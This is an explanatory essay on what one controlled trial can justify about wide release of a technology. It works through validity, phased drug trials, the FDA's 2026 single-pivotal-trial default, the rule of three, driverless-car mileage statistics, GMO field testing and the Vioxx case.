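# What a single controlled trial can justify about deploying a whole technology

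## What a trial shows and what a release decision assumes

A controlled trial tests a new product under supervision on a limited number of people, fields or streets, with a comparison to show what would have happened without it. Regulators rely on such trials when deciding whether a company may sell a drug, farmers may plant a genetically modified crop, or driverless taxis may carry passengers across a whole city. The trial is almost always far smaller than the use that follows it.

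When a trial goes well, the investigators can claim roughly that the product did no detectable harm to these users, under supervision, over the months of the trial. A regulator who then allows general release relies on a much bigger claim, that everyone may use products of this class, without supervision and with no end date. Regulators have to make this jump somewhere or they would never release anything, but the trial data alone do not justify it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011), argued that randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides who gets the new treatment, warrant no prediction about practice "without a series of strong assumptions". *Randomised trials in context*, a review that draws on Cartwright's work, argues that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of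 the people in it, but that further evidence is needed to show whether it will help people elsewhere.

### Terms

A trial has internal validity if it correctly measured the effect on the subjects it studied, under the trial's own conditions. If doctors give a new blood-pressure drug to their healthier patients and the old drug to the sicker ones, the new drug will look better even if the two work equally well, and the trial lacks internal validity. A trial has external validity if the effect also holds for other people, places, times, scales or products. The paper *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a medicine that lowers blood pressure in patients in Germany but may not do so in Mexico, where diet and working conditions differ.

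Randomisation solves only the first problem. According to a statistics textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), external validity depends on how the investigators recruited their subjects, and the result carries over if the subjects are a representative sample of the population that matters. Regulators seldom have such a sample. Drug trials enrol volunteers, and a pilot runs where a company and a city have agreed to run it. Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2015), quote a definition by the economist Charles Manski that is close to the regulator's own problem. It says an experiment has external validity if outcomes in the treated group have the same distribution as outcomes in an actual programme. This is demanding because it covers the whole distribution. An experiment fails this standard if a rare disaster occurs in the programme but never in the trial, even if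 the averages agree.

A trial's result may depend on where it is run. *When randomization is not enough* (Omerovic, Råmunddal and colleagues, 2026) compares two large trials of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, in patients whose heart's pumping function was largely intact after a heart attack. One trial enrolled 8,505 patients in Spain and Italy and found no significant reduction in deaths or major cardiovascular events. The other enrolled 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark and found a 15% lower rate of a combined outcome (hazard ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.98), mostly because of fewer non-fatal heart attacks. A regulator who had seen only one trial would have reached a verdict that depended on which one it was. Omerovic and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that both results may be right in their own setting, perhaps because southern European hospitals offer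 more intensive rehabilitation, which leaves less room for the drug to help. The evidence for this is weak because the trials also used different beta-blockers and counted different events. Their confidence intervals also overlap, so the real disagreement may be smaller than the labels "neutral" and "positive" suggest.

Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, complained that regulators, journals and funders seem to give external validity a low priority. Rothwell attributed this partly to the fact that reviewers can judge a trial's internal validity from first principles, but need detailed knowledge of the disease and how doctors ordinarily treat it to judge external validity.

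The comparator is what the new technology is tested against in the trial, such as an older drug or a conventional crop. The choice matters because a driverless car may crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober professional. A pilot is supervised real use by a limited number of users or in a limited area, such as a driverless taxi service in a few districts. A gate is a decision point at which someone allows or refuses the next, wider stage based on stated evidence. The best-known example is a drug regulator's approval before sale. A technology class is a group of products that fall under one rule, such as statins or gene-edited plants.

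Containment means the measures that keep a trial's effects inside the trial, such as a bare strip around a plot of modified maize. The better the containment, the less the trial can show about what happens without it. If no pollen leaves the plot, for example, the trial yields no data on what escaped pollen does.

### How three systems stage their evidence

One small test is a poor basis for unlimited use, so regulators usually widen use in stages. The main European text on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), calls this the "step by step" principle. Under recital 24 of its preamble, developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if evaluation of the earlier ones, for human health and the environment, indicates that they can. Recital 25 adds that no GMO intended for release may be considered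 for the market without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect. For a crop, field testing means planting it outdoors under restrictions before it may be sold. A developer who had tested a crop thoroughly, but only in ecosystems that its use would not affect, would not have met this condition.

The same legislators wanted safeguards to continue after the last field trial because, as they explained in recital 4, living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and the effects may be irreversible. They wanted a plan for monitoring after marketing to catch delayed or unforeseen effects, a first consent limited to a fixed period, and some means of retrieving the organism if a severe risk appeared. They also wanted risks assessed case by case, but exempted organisms made with certain older techniques that have a long safety record. In the United States, the National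 Research Council's *Environmental Effects of Transgenic Plants* (2002) found that small-scale tests before commercialisation cannot assess some types of environmental effect at all, which means the first real test for those effects is the release itself.

Drug developers run phase trials, a series of human trials that usually get larger. The typical figures below come from *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

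| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, efficacy | About 33% |
| III | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Benefit in a specific population; most of the safety data | 25–30% |
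| IV | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety monitoring on the market | – |

If you multiply the shares in the last column, about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase I get through phase III. Most drugs that looked acceptable in a small early trial therefore drop out later, though not always because they turned out to be harmful or useless. *Phases of an investigation*, the legal definition in the eCFR (the online US Code of Federal Regulations), gives similar numbers and allows the phases to overlap. Most of the evidence for release comes from phase III. The FDA long expected two large trials in that phase, but it loosened this rule in February 2026.

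The table makes the conclusions a regulator can justifiably draw from phase III results look more settled than they are. The FDA's current guide describes these trials as a test of benefit in "a specific population". An older FDA handbook page, *Phase 3 Clinical Studies*, treats trials of the same size as an adequate basis for extrapolating to the general population. The patients are no different in the two descriptions, but the older one adds the assumption that the general population resembles the few thousand people who took part.

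The third system is the regulatory sandbox, a scheme that relaxes some legal rules for a pilot in exchange for supervision and reporting. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. In the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for regulators, companies first apply to take part, and the regulator designs the sandbox and consults on the design. Before testing, the regulator and the participants draw up a plan that sets out what the company will test and how, what would count as success, and how to wind the test down if it goes wrong. Tests can be as short as eight to ten weeks or as long as several years, with the longer ones for less mature technologies such as driverless cars. At the end the regulator may prohibit the product, approve it under the existing rules, or approve it on condition that the product or the rules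 change. Under the toolkit, a test is "successful" if it ran as planned, and success does not give the company a right to sell the product.

Sandboxes tend to produce weaker evidence than drug trials. The OECD asks regulators to collect baseline data before the test begins, which allows a before-and-after comparison, but other things change over the same months and there is no random assignment. There is also little evidence on how well sandboxes work. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes a study, cited by supporters, in which companies in the UK scheme raised significantly more capital than comparable outsiders. That result is evidence about investors and has little bearing on whether customers were harmed.

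Use of sandboxes is growing anyway, increasingly for AI. According to *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 37% of applications to its sandbox and advice service involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, every member state must set up or join a sandbox for AI systems. Companies that follow the supervising authority's guidance in a sandbox in good faith escape administrative fines, though they stay liable for damage to third parties. Only Spain's sandbox was running when Marcelin reviewed them, with 12 high-risk systems in it. The other member states now have until 2 August 2027 to meet the requirement, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

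The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collected proposals to require approval for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, much as the FDA does for drugs. One proposal was a government licence before wide deployment. The report found that AI companies then faced no equivalent of the FDA's control over market entry. The institute also doubted that the FDA's approach would transfer easily to AI, because nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose system in advance, so nobody can test them all.

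### The chain from trial to release

In all three systems, someone who moves from a good trial to general release is assuming six things.

1. The result is real. Neither chance nor bias produced it.
2. Serious harms would have shown. The trial was large enough and long enough, and the investigators were looking for the right things.
3. Other users and places are like the ones in the trial.
4. Full scale and later years are like the trial. This fails when there is a scale effect, a benefit or harm that depends on how many others use the technology.
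5. Other products in the class are like the one in the trial.
6. Mistakes can be undone. If one of the other assumptions proves false, someone will notice and can withdraw the product before the damage is permanent.

Each link needs its own evidence, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next. Random allocation supports the first link but not the third. Doubling the number of patients in the same hospitals makes a chance result less likely and rare side effects easier to see, but the regulator learns nothing more about other hospitals. Field testing in the ecosystems a crop could affect, as recital 25 requires, bears on the third link but much less on the fourth, because a test in the right region may still cover only ten fields.

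Small doubts also add up. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure of the first assumption, and 90% sure of each of the next four given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. No regulator has numbers this exact, but for the same reason a reviewer can find each step reasonable and still have weak grounds for the release as a whole.

A narrower release needs fewer of these assumptions. If a regulator approves one drug for the kind of patient who took part in the trial, the fifth assumption drops out and the third is reduced to whether those patients were typical. Much of the practical skill lies in limiting the approval to what the evidence supports, which often costs less than running another trial.

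The sixth assumption, that a mistake can be undone, concerns how much harm follows if the others are wrong. Where withdrawal is quick and complete, a regulator can accept weaker evidence for the other assumptions and learn from use. A bank can switch off a faulty budgeting app in an afternoon, but a gene that has spread into wild plants cannot be withdrawn so easily. Withdrawal can be difficult even for drugs, which do not reproduce. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's ability to act, and its record of acting successfully, drop significantly once a product is on the market. The power to recall a product is therefore only partial evidence that a mistake can be undone.

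The first five are listed in order of dependence. If the trial's own result is wrong, there is nothing to carry over to other people or other products. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* states that a causal inference without internal validity cannot gain external validity by being generalised. A regulator with a single trial therefore has to start with whether its result is sound.

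## Checking the trial's own result: when one trial is enough

A trial can give the wrong answer because of bias, where something other than the drug makes one group do better, or because of chance. Investigators try to remove bias through the trial's design. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, calls for a design that can separate the drug's effect from the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

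### What the design secures

Back pain often gets better within weeks whatever the patient takes, so a 60% recovery rate on a new painkiller means little without a control group, a set of similar patients who did not take it. Investigators sometimes use old medical records as the control, but the FDA warns that such comparisons often have a high potential for bias, because earlier patients may have been sicker or had different care. Some trials are designed to show only that a new drug is no worse than an older one. If the two drugs perform alike, the trial alone cannot show whether both worked or neither did.

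Randomisation stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards the new drug. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, even in ways that nobody thought to measure, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck would produce. But if many patients drop out later, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. And if side effects reveal who is on the real drug, hope can affect results such as how far a patient walks in six minutes. The FDA may disregard a randomised, placebo-controlled trial for either reason.

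Investigators also have to name their main outcome before they see the data. Suppose they measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, each with a 2.5% chance of looking like a benefit. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Similarly, a company that runs five trials of a useless drug has about a 12% chance of at least one success. The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) says that one favourable study among several failed attempts is not persuasive unless there is a strong argument for discounting the failures. A regulator who relies on one trial therefore needs to know how many others the company ran.

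### How often a positive result is wrong

A false positive is a trial that appears to show a benefit from a drug that has none. By convention, a drug trial succeeds if luck alone would produce a result at least as good no more than 2.5% of the time (a one-sided significance level of 0.025). Out of 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would pass one trial, and about 6 of those would pass a second, independent trial (10,000 × 0.025² = 6.25).

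These figures show how often a useless drug passes. The regulator wants to know how likely a drug that has passed is to work. That also depends on the trial's power, which is the chance that a working drug will pass, and on the prior, which is the share of drugs entering such trials that work.

Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials, 100 of them work, and power is 90%. On average, 90 working drugs and 22.5 of the 900 useless ones pass, so a positive result is right 80% of the time. If the drugs that passed go through a second trial, 81 working drugs and about 0.6 useless ones remain, so about 99% of the drugs that pass both trials work. But patients also lose nine more working drugs, which fail the second trial by chance.

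| Share of candidates that work | Chance the drug works after one positive trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 93% |
| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

So one trial may be enough for a drug that was already likely to work, but almost useless for one that was unlikely to. About 25–30% of drugs get through phase III, which suggests that the typical prior is above 10%, although companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons. The prior also varies between fields. The European drug regulator's *Points to Consider on Application with 1. Meta-Analyses; 2. One Pivotal Study* (EMEA, 2001) recommends planning more than one late-stage trial where earlier studies in the field have failed, or where nobody knows how the drug works.

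### The FDA's new default

Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works. The FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence", but two trials remained the official norm.

In February 2026 Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, changed that norm in a medical journal. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the agency's default basis for approving new products. A pivotal trial is one of the main trials supporting an application for approval.

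The authors accept the arithmetic above and give the same figures of 250 and 6 in 10,000, but they object that it describes a world in which companies test inert substances. Today, they argue, developers often know how a drug acts on the body and can watch intermediate changes along the way, so a positive trial adds to a larger body of evidence. In terms of the table, they are saying that modern drugs start on a lower row, with a higher prior. The argument is reasonable, but they don't estimate the prior, so readers can't tell from their article how many more useless drugs the new default would let through.

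The main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on improved blood counts. It needed little further proof because the biology was well understood and the effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates. But imatinib was chosen as an example because it succeeded, and a regulator also needs to know how many drugs looked equally promising at that stage and then failed.

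### What counts as confirmatory evidence

The trade publication Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* refers to seven categories that the FDA set out in 2023:

- trials of the same drug in a closely related disease
- evidence of how the drug works, such as a measured effect on its target in the body
- results in animals with a similar disease
- evidence from other drugs of the same class
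- records of how the disease develops without the drug
- real-world evidence, such as data from medical records and patient registries
- results in patients who received the drug outside a trial before approval.

Confirmatory evidence can be much weaker than a second trial. With 90% power, a drug that works is 36 times as likely to pass a trial as a useless one (0.9 ÷ 0.025). Confirmatory evidence would have to separate good drugs from bad ones just as sharply to fully replace a second trial. Suppose reviewers find a convincing mechanism for 90% of the drugs that work and 45% of those that don't. If 10% of the drugs tested work, a drug that has passed one trial has an 80% chance of working. Finding a convincing mechanism would raise that to 89%, while passing a second trial would raise it to 99%. Even 89% may be too high, because a plausible mechanism is often the reason the company tested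 the drug, and then the 10% prior already includes it.

In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FDA generally expects a sound but unremarkable single trial to be backed by strong confirmatory evidence from other well-controlled trials, either of the same drug in a related disease or of approved drugs in the same class that work in a similar way. If no such evidence exists, the trial must be "highly persuasive", which typically means a broad range of patients, an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, and consistent results across subgroups. Evidence from early-phase studies may then be enough confirmation. The draft mentions the drug's mechanism as confirmation in its own right mainly under "flexibility" for severe or rare diseases, for instance where a drug corrects the single genetic defect behind an illness. This is much more cautious than the journal article.

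Prasad and Makary would still consider asking for more than one trial in three situations. The first is when a drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific", meaning that it is unclear or that the drug does many things at once. The second is when the outcome is short-term, fluctuates easily or is a surrogate, a measurement such as a blood count that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. The third is when the trial has some underlying weakness. Their best example, imatinib, was approved based on a surrogate, so it falls into a group for which they might want a second trial.

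In the draft, the FDA warns that the usual 0.025 significance level may let through too many false positives when a poorly understood mechanism or disease makes the prior low. In such cases, the agency may ask for a stricter level in the single trial.

### The objections

The paper answers the expected criticism that the agency is lowering its standards by saying that the FDA also approved ineffective and unsafe drugs under the old rule, and that no number of trials helps if the control group is poor or the investigators choose their analysis after the trial. Both points are true, but they show only that two trials are not sufficient. A second trial can still reduce errors due to chance by a factor of 40. The paper also suggests that standards may rise because reviewers can give all their attention to one trial. That is possible, and worth checking in a few years against the number of drugs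 withdrawn.

Other critics doubted that much had changed. The trade news site BioPharma Dive cites an analysis in which more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the US market with one pivotal trial. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* puts the share for 2024 at 66%. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies per approval had been one since 2017, and voiced concern about the strength of the evidence. Prasad and Makary answer that defaults influence how people and institutions behave, so a formal change matters. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* says that, in practice, the FDA now has to explain why one trial isn't enough, whereas companies previously had to justify relying on one.

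That matters most for common diseases, where the FDA had usually asked for two trials. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA oncology division director, told BioSpace that in diabetes or high cholesterol even one large, well-controlled trial may not show all the benefits and risks, because so many people will take the drug. The article doesn't address this specifically, beyond citing the general right to demand more studies. The June draft goes further, listing an unrepresentative trial, or one too small to judge safety, as a reason for a second trial, though a company may propose a better single trial instead.

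Several critics objected to the way the FDA made the change. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, complained in Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that the announcement was a short opinion piece that cited no data behind the decision and named no one who had been consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the additional factors in the article reasonable but wanted more detail than a journal article has room for. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre for many years, said the policy and its handling were one reason for leaving the agency.

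### Where the policy stands

The FDA has since issued formal guidance, but only as a draft. Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the June draft expands its discussion of how a single trial can suffice, and gives 22 September as the deadline for comments. In early December, Clinical Supply Leader still described the guidance as a draft and referred to Prasad and Makary by their former posts. The draft never calls one trial the default. A final version would replace the 1998 guidance but would not bind the FDA. The 1997 law has not changed, so new leaders could return to expecting two trials without asking Congress.

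Europe has not followed. Its regulator has accepted applications with one pivotal trial since at least 2001, but EMEA guidance requires that trial to be "exceptionally compelling", usually with statistical evidence considerably stronger than the conventional level. In September 2026, the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader.

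### What a second trial adds

If chance were the only problem, a bigger trial would do as well as a second one. Requiring a single trial to meet a significance level of 0.000625 lets through as many useless drugs as requiring two ordinary trials to succeed, and the single trial needs only about 1.9 times as many patients as one ordinary trial to keep 90% power. Califf told Al-Faruque that many of the large heart trials from his academic career essentially met the two-trial statistical standard.

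But in 1998 the FDA gave other reasons for wanting independent confirmation. A trial may have a bias that nobody has noticed. Its result may depend on one hospital or investigator, for example because of the local diet or the way doctors there define the disease. Occasionally someone has committed fraud. Recruiting more patients through the same people, under the same protocol, doesn't solve any of these problems.

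Suppose one trial design in 20 has a hidden flaw that always makes a useless drug look good. A useless drug then passes one ordinary trial about 7.4% of the time. The larger, stricter trial lowers this only to about 5.1%, as does an exact repeat of the first trial, because any flaw in the design remains. Adding a second trial with a different design and a separate 1-in-20 risk of a flaw lowers it to about 0.5%. The FDA warned in both 1998 and 2026 that exact repeats can reproduce a design's bias.

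A large trial spread over many hospitals gives some of this protection, and under the EMEA guidance, no single centre should dominate the result. But all the hospitals still follow one protocol, with the same main outcome and eligibility rules, and they share the same risk of practical failure. Clinical Supply Leader assumes a 4% chance that a supply or handling problem ruins a trial's data. On that assumption, running two independent trials instead of one reduces a company's chance of ending up with no sound data to 0.16%.

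A second trial can also include different patients. The FDA gives the example of a new diabetes drug tested in one trial in people treated only with diet and exercise, and in another in people already taking two or three other drugs. If other investigators run the second trial at other hospitals, a positive result checks the first trial's result and also applies to patients the first trial left out.

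## Working out which harms the trial could have detected

A sound trial can show that a drug works and still be too small to reveal that it sometimes kills. If none of the 1,000 people who took a drug in a trial had liver failure, the drug may never cause it, or may cause it in one patient in 5,000. Investigators can calculate how common a harm could be and still go undetected in a trial of a given size.

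### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms each patient independently with probability p. One patient escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n patients in the trial escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate of harm that would let everyone escape less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If a harm does not occur in n independent uses, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

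For 3,000 patients, the top of the usual range for phase III, the limit is 1 in 1,000 if they all took the drug and 1 in 500 if half were in the control group. If doctors later prescribe the drug to two million people, then based on the trial alone, a harm that affected nobody in the trial could still affect up to 4,000 of them, though the true number may well be zero.

A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not occurring in any of the 3,000 patients. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, 30,000 people would have to take the drug. Even then, the investigators might not attribute a single case to the drug, because people also get liver failure for other reasons. If one case occurs in the trial, the upper limit on the harm's rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

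### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars, with miles in place of patients. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

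Those figures assume a perfect record. Measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. A much larger improvement would be easier to show. Cars with a true death rate 90% below the human one would have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

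In 2016 even the easiest of these tests looked out of reach, since Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of that project, had covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is very close to Kalra and Paddock's number, but it doesn't mean Waymo has passed their test. The formula requires no deaths, whoever was at fault, and a single one would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo explains on its Safety Impact page that it doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

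The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had roughly 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,025 over the same distance in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, too large to be due to chance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the company gives a reduction of 95%. These are Waymo's own comparisons, though it publishes the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

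Some crashes will happen no matter how well the cars drive. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

A count of zero proves more when more events were expected. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars had no crashes involving serious injury or death in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles, and the company's page lists a 100% reduction for each city. The table gives the probability of each zero if Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, based on the company's figures for its mileage and human crash rates.

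| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of seeing none if the cars were no safer than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 29% |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 7% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | Under 0.1% |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there, but the Atlanta result is very weak evidence, because cars no safer than human drivers would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of the same record.

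Because deaths are so rare, Waymo has also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on mileage. It reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that people make, but old human crashes can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a machine would make.

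In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that there was no proven, practical way to establish a driverless car's safety before widespread use. Kalra recommended starting with lower-risk pilots in constrained environments, partly because human drivers would keep causing avoidable crashes while everyone waited for proof.

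### Small changes in common outcomes

The rule of three works for harms so rare that none occurred in the trial. Other harms are slight increases in events that are already common, such as heart attacks among older patients. Investigators then see events in both groups and have to tell a real difference from ordinary variation. Their chance of detecting a harm of a given size is the trial's power to detect it.

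For an outcome that investigators measure on a scale, such as the number of insects per plant, a standard approximation for the number of plots in each group is

n ≈ 21 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between plots that received the same treatment, and δ is the difference to be detected. The 21 corresponds to 90% power at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference means four times as many plots, and so does doubling the variation.

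Insect numbers vary widely from plot to plot. In its 2002 review, the National Research Council took published counts of the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars damage maize, from three environments with four replicates (repeat plots) each. From their variation, it calculated that researchers would need 134 replicates to detect a 10% difference in density, but only 10 to detect a doubling. Seed companies run hundreds of yield trials to demonstrate a 3% gain because farmers will pay for it. The council observed that nobody tests an environmental risk on that scale before a crop goes on sale, even though a 10% drop in survival could decide whether an endangered species recovers.

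The safety tests that companies submitted for early insect-resistant crops were smaller still. Marvier (2002), in *Improving Risk Assessment for Nontarget Safety of Transgenic Crops*, reviewed 29 experiments on bees, earthworms and other animals that the crops were not meant to kill. Most had two to six replicates. Only five studies gave enough detail to calculate their statistical power. One of the five had a 90% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in survival, growth or reproduction. None had a 90% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, which would have taken 16 to 39 replicates. Yet in the studies Marvier reviewed, the companies always treated the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety.

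The companies did generally feed the animals 10 to 100 times the dose that kills half of the target pests. If bees survive that, a much lower dose in the field is less likely to hurt them. But a high dose can't fully make up for a short test. The earthworm experiments typically lasted 14 days, and earthworms live for about a year in the wild.

Investigators can choose the smallest harm that would matter and calculate the sample size needed to detect it, as the planners of Britain's farm-scale trials of herbicide-tolerant crops did. If they can't run a trial that large, they can at least publish how large a harm their trial would probably have missed.

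### What drug trials missed

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how a trial can miss a common harm. The FDA approved it in 1999. In the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, about 8,000 arthritis patients took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

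The answer came from APPROVe, a trial in 2,586 patients that Merck ran to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. This time Merck compared the drug with a placebo. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo, and the difference emerged only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

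The rule of three would not have helped here, because some patients in both groups had heart attacks. The trials needed more patients, more time and a suitable comparator. In APPROVe, about 1.5 events occurred per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.8 on placebo. At those rates, a six-month trial with 500 patients in each group would record about four events on rofecoxib and two on placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. According to MDedge, a medical news site, most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

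Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) measured how often serious safety problems are found after approval. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported that 32% had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent label warning), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Safety events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biological products and drugs that the FDA had approved on an accelerated timetable or close to its deadline.

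So trials routinely miss harms serious enough for a warning, but the FDA rarely concludes that a drug should never have been on sale. Only about 1% of the drugs in the study left the market for safety reasons. Warnings can also take years. An earlier study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years, and found that only half of the new boxed warnings came within the first seven years.

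A more recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), counted routine additions to the label's warnings as safety actions, which Downing's team did not. It found that 69% of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. Excluding the routine additions, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal. The higher overall figure therefore doesn't show that trials have become worse at finding serious harms, although these drugs have also had less time for problems to appear.

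### The effect of reach

A product that reaches many people can do a lot of harm at a rate too low for any pilot to detect. If a harm affects one user in a million each week, there is a 99% chance that a pilot with 10,000 users will have no cases in a given week, and a 90% chance that it will have none in ten weeks. Among 1.2 billion users, the same harm affects about 1,200 people every week.

A ten-week pilot with 10,000 users covers 100,000 user-weeks. If no harm occurs, the rule of three excludes only rates above 30 per million user-weeks. A rate just under that limit would harm almost 36,000 people a week among 1.2 billion users. Lowering the limit to one per million user-weeks would take nearly six years with the same number of users, or 30 times as many users over the same ten weeks.

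Whether the total or the rate of harm matters more depends on what the product replaces. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, while the number per mile fell. If those journeys would otherwise have had a human driver, the falling rate is the better guide, and the city is probably safer with the extra cars. When a product causes a new kind of harm, there is no existing harm of that kind for it to reduce, so the regulator should look at the total.

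### When the rule fails

The derivation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is correct only if the uses are independent. Suppose 30 hospitals treat 100 patients each, and a device harms either every patient in a hospital or none, depending on the local power supply. The trial then has 30 independent observations, not 3,000. If no patient is harmed, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about one hospital in ten.

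Driverless cars share software, so they are prone to the same mistake in the same place. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

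A trial can't detect harms or near misses that its investigators don't record. These incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so the crash statistics didn't include them. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them. It can therefore have an excellent record over 270 million miles while the state still has good reason to keep Waymo's cars off freeways.

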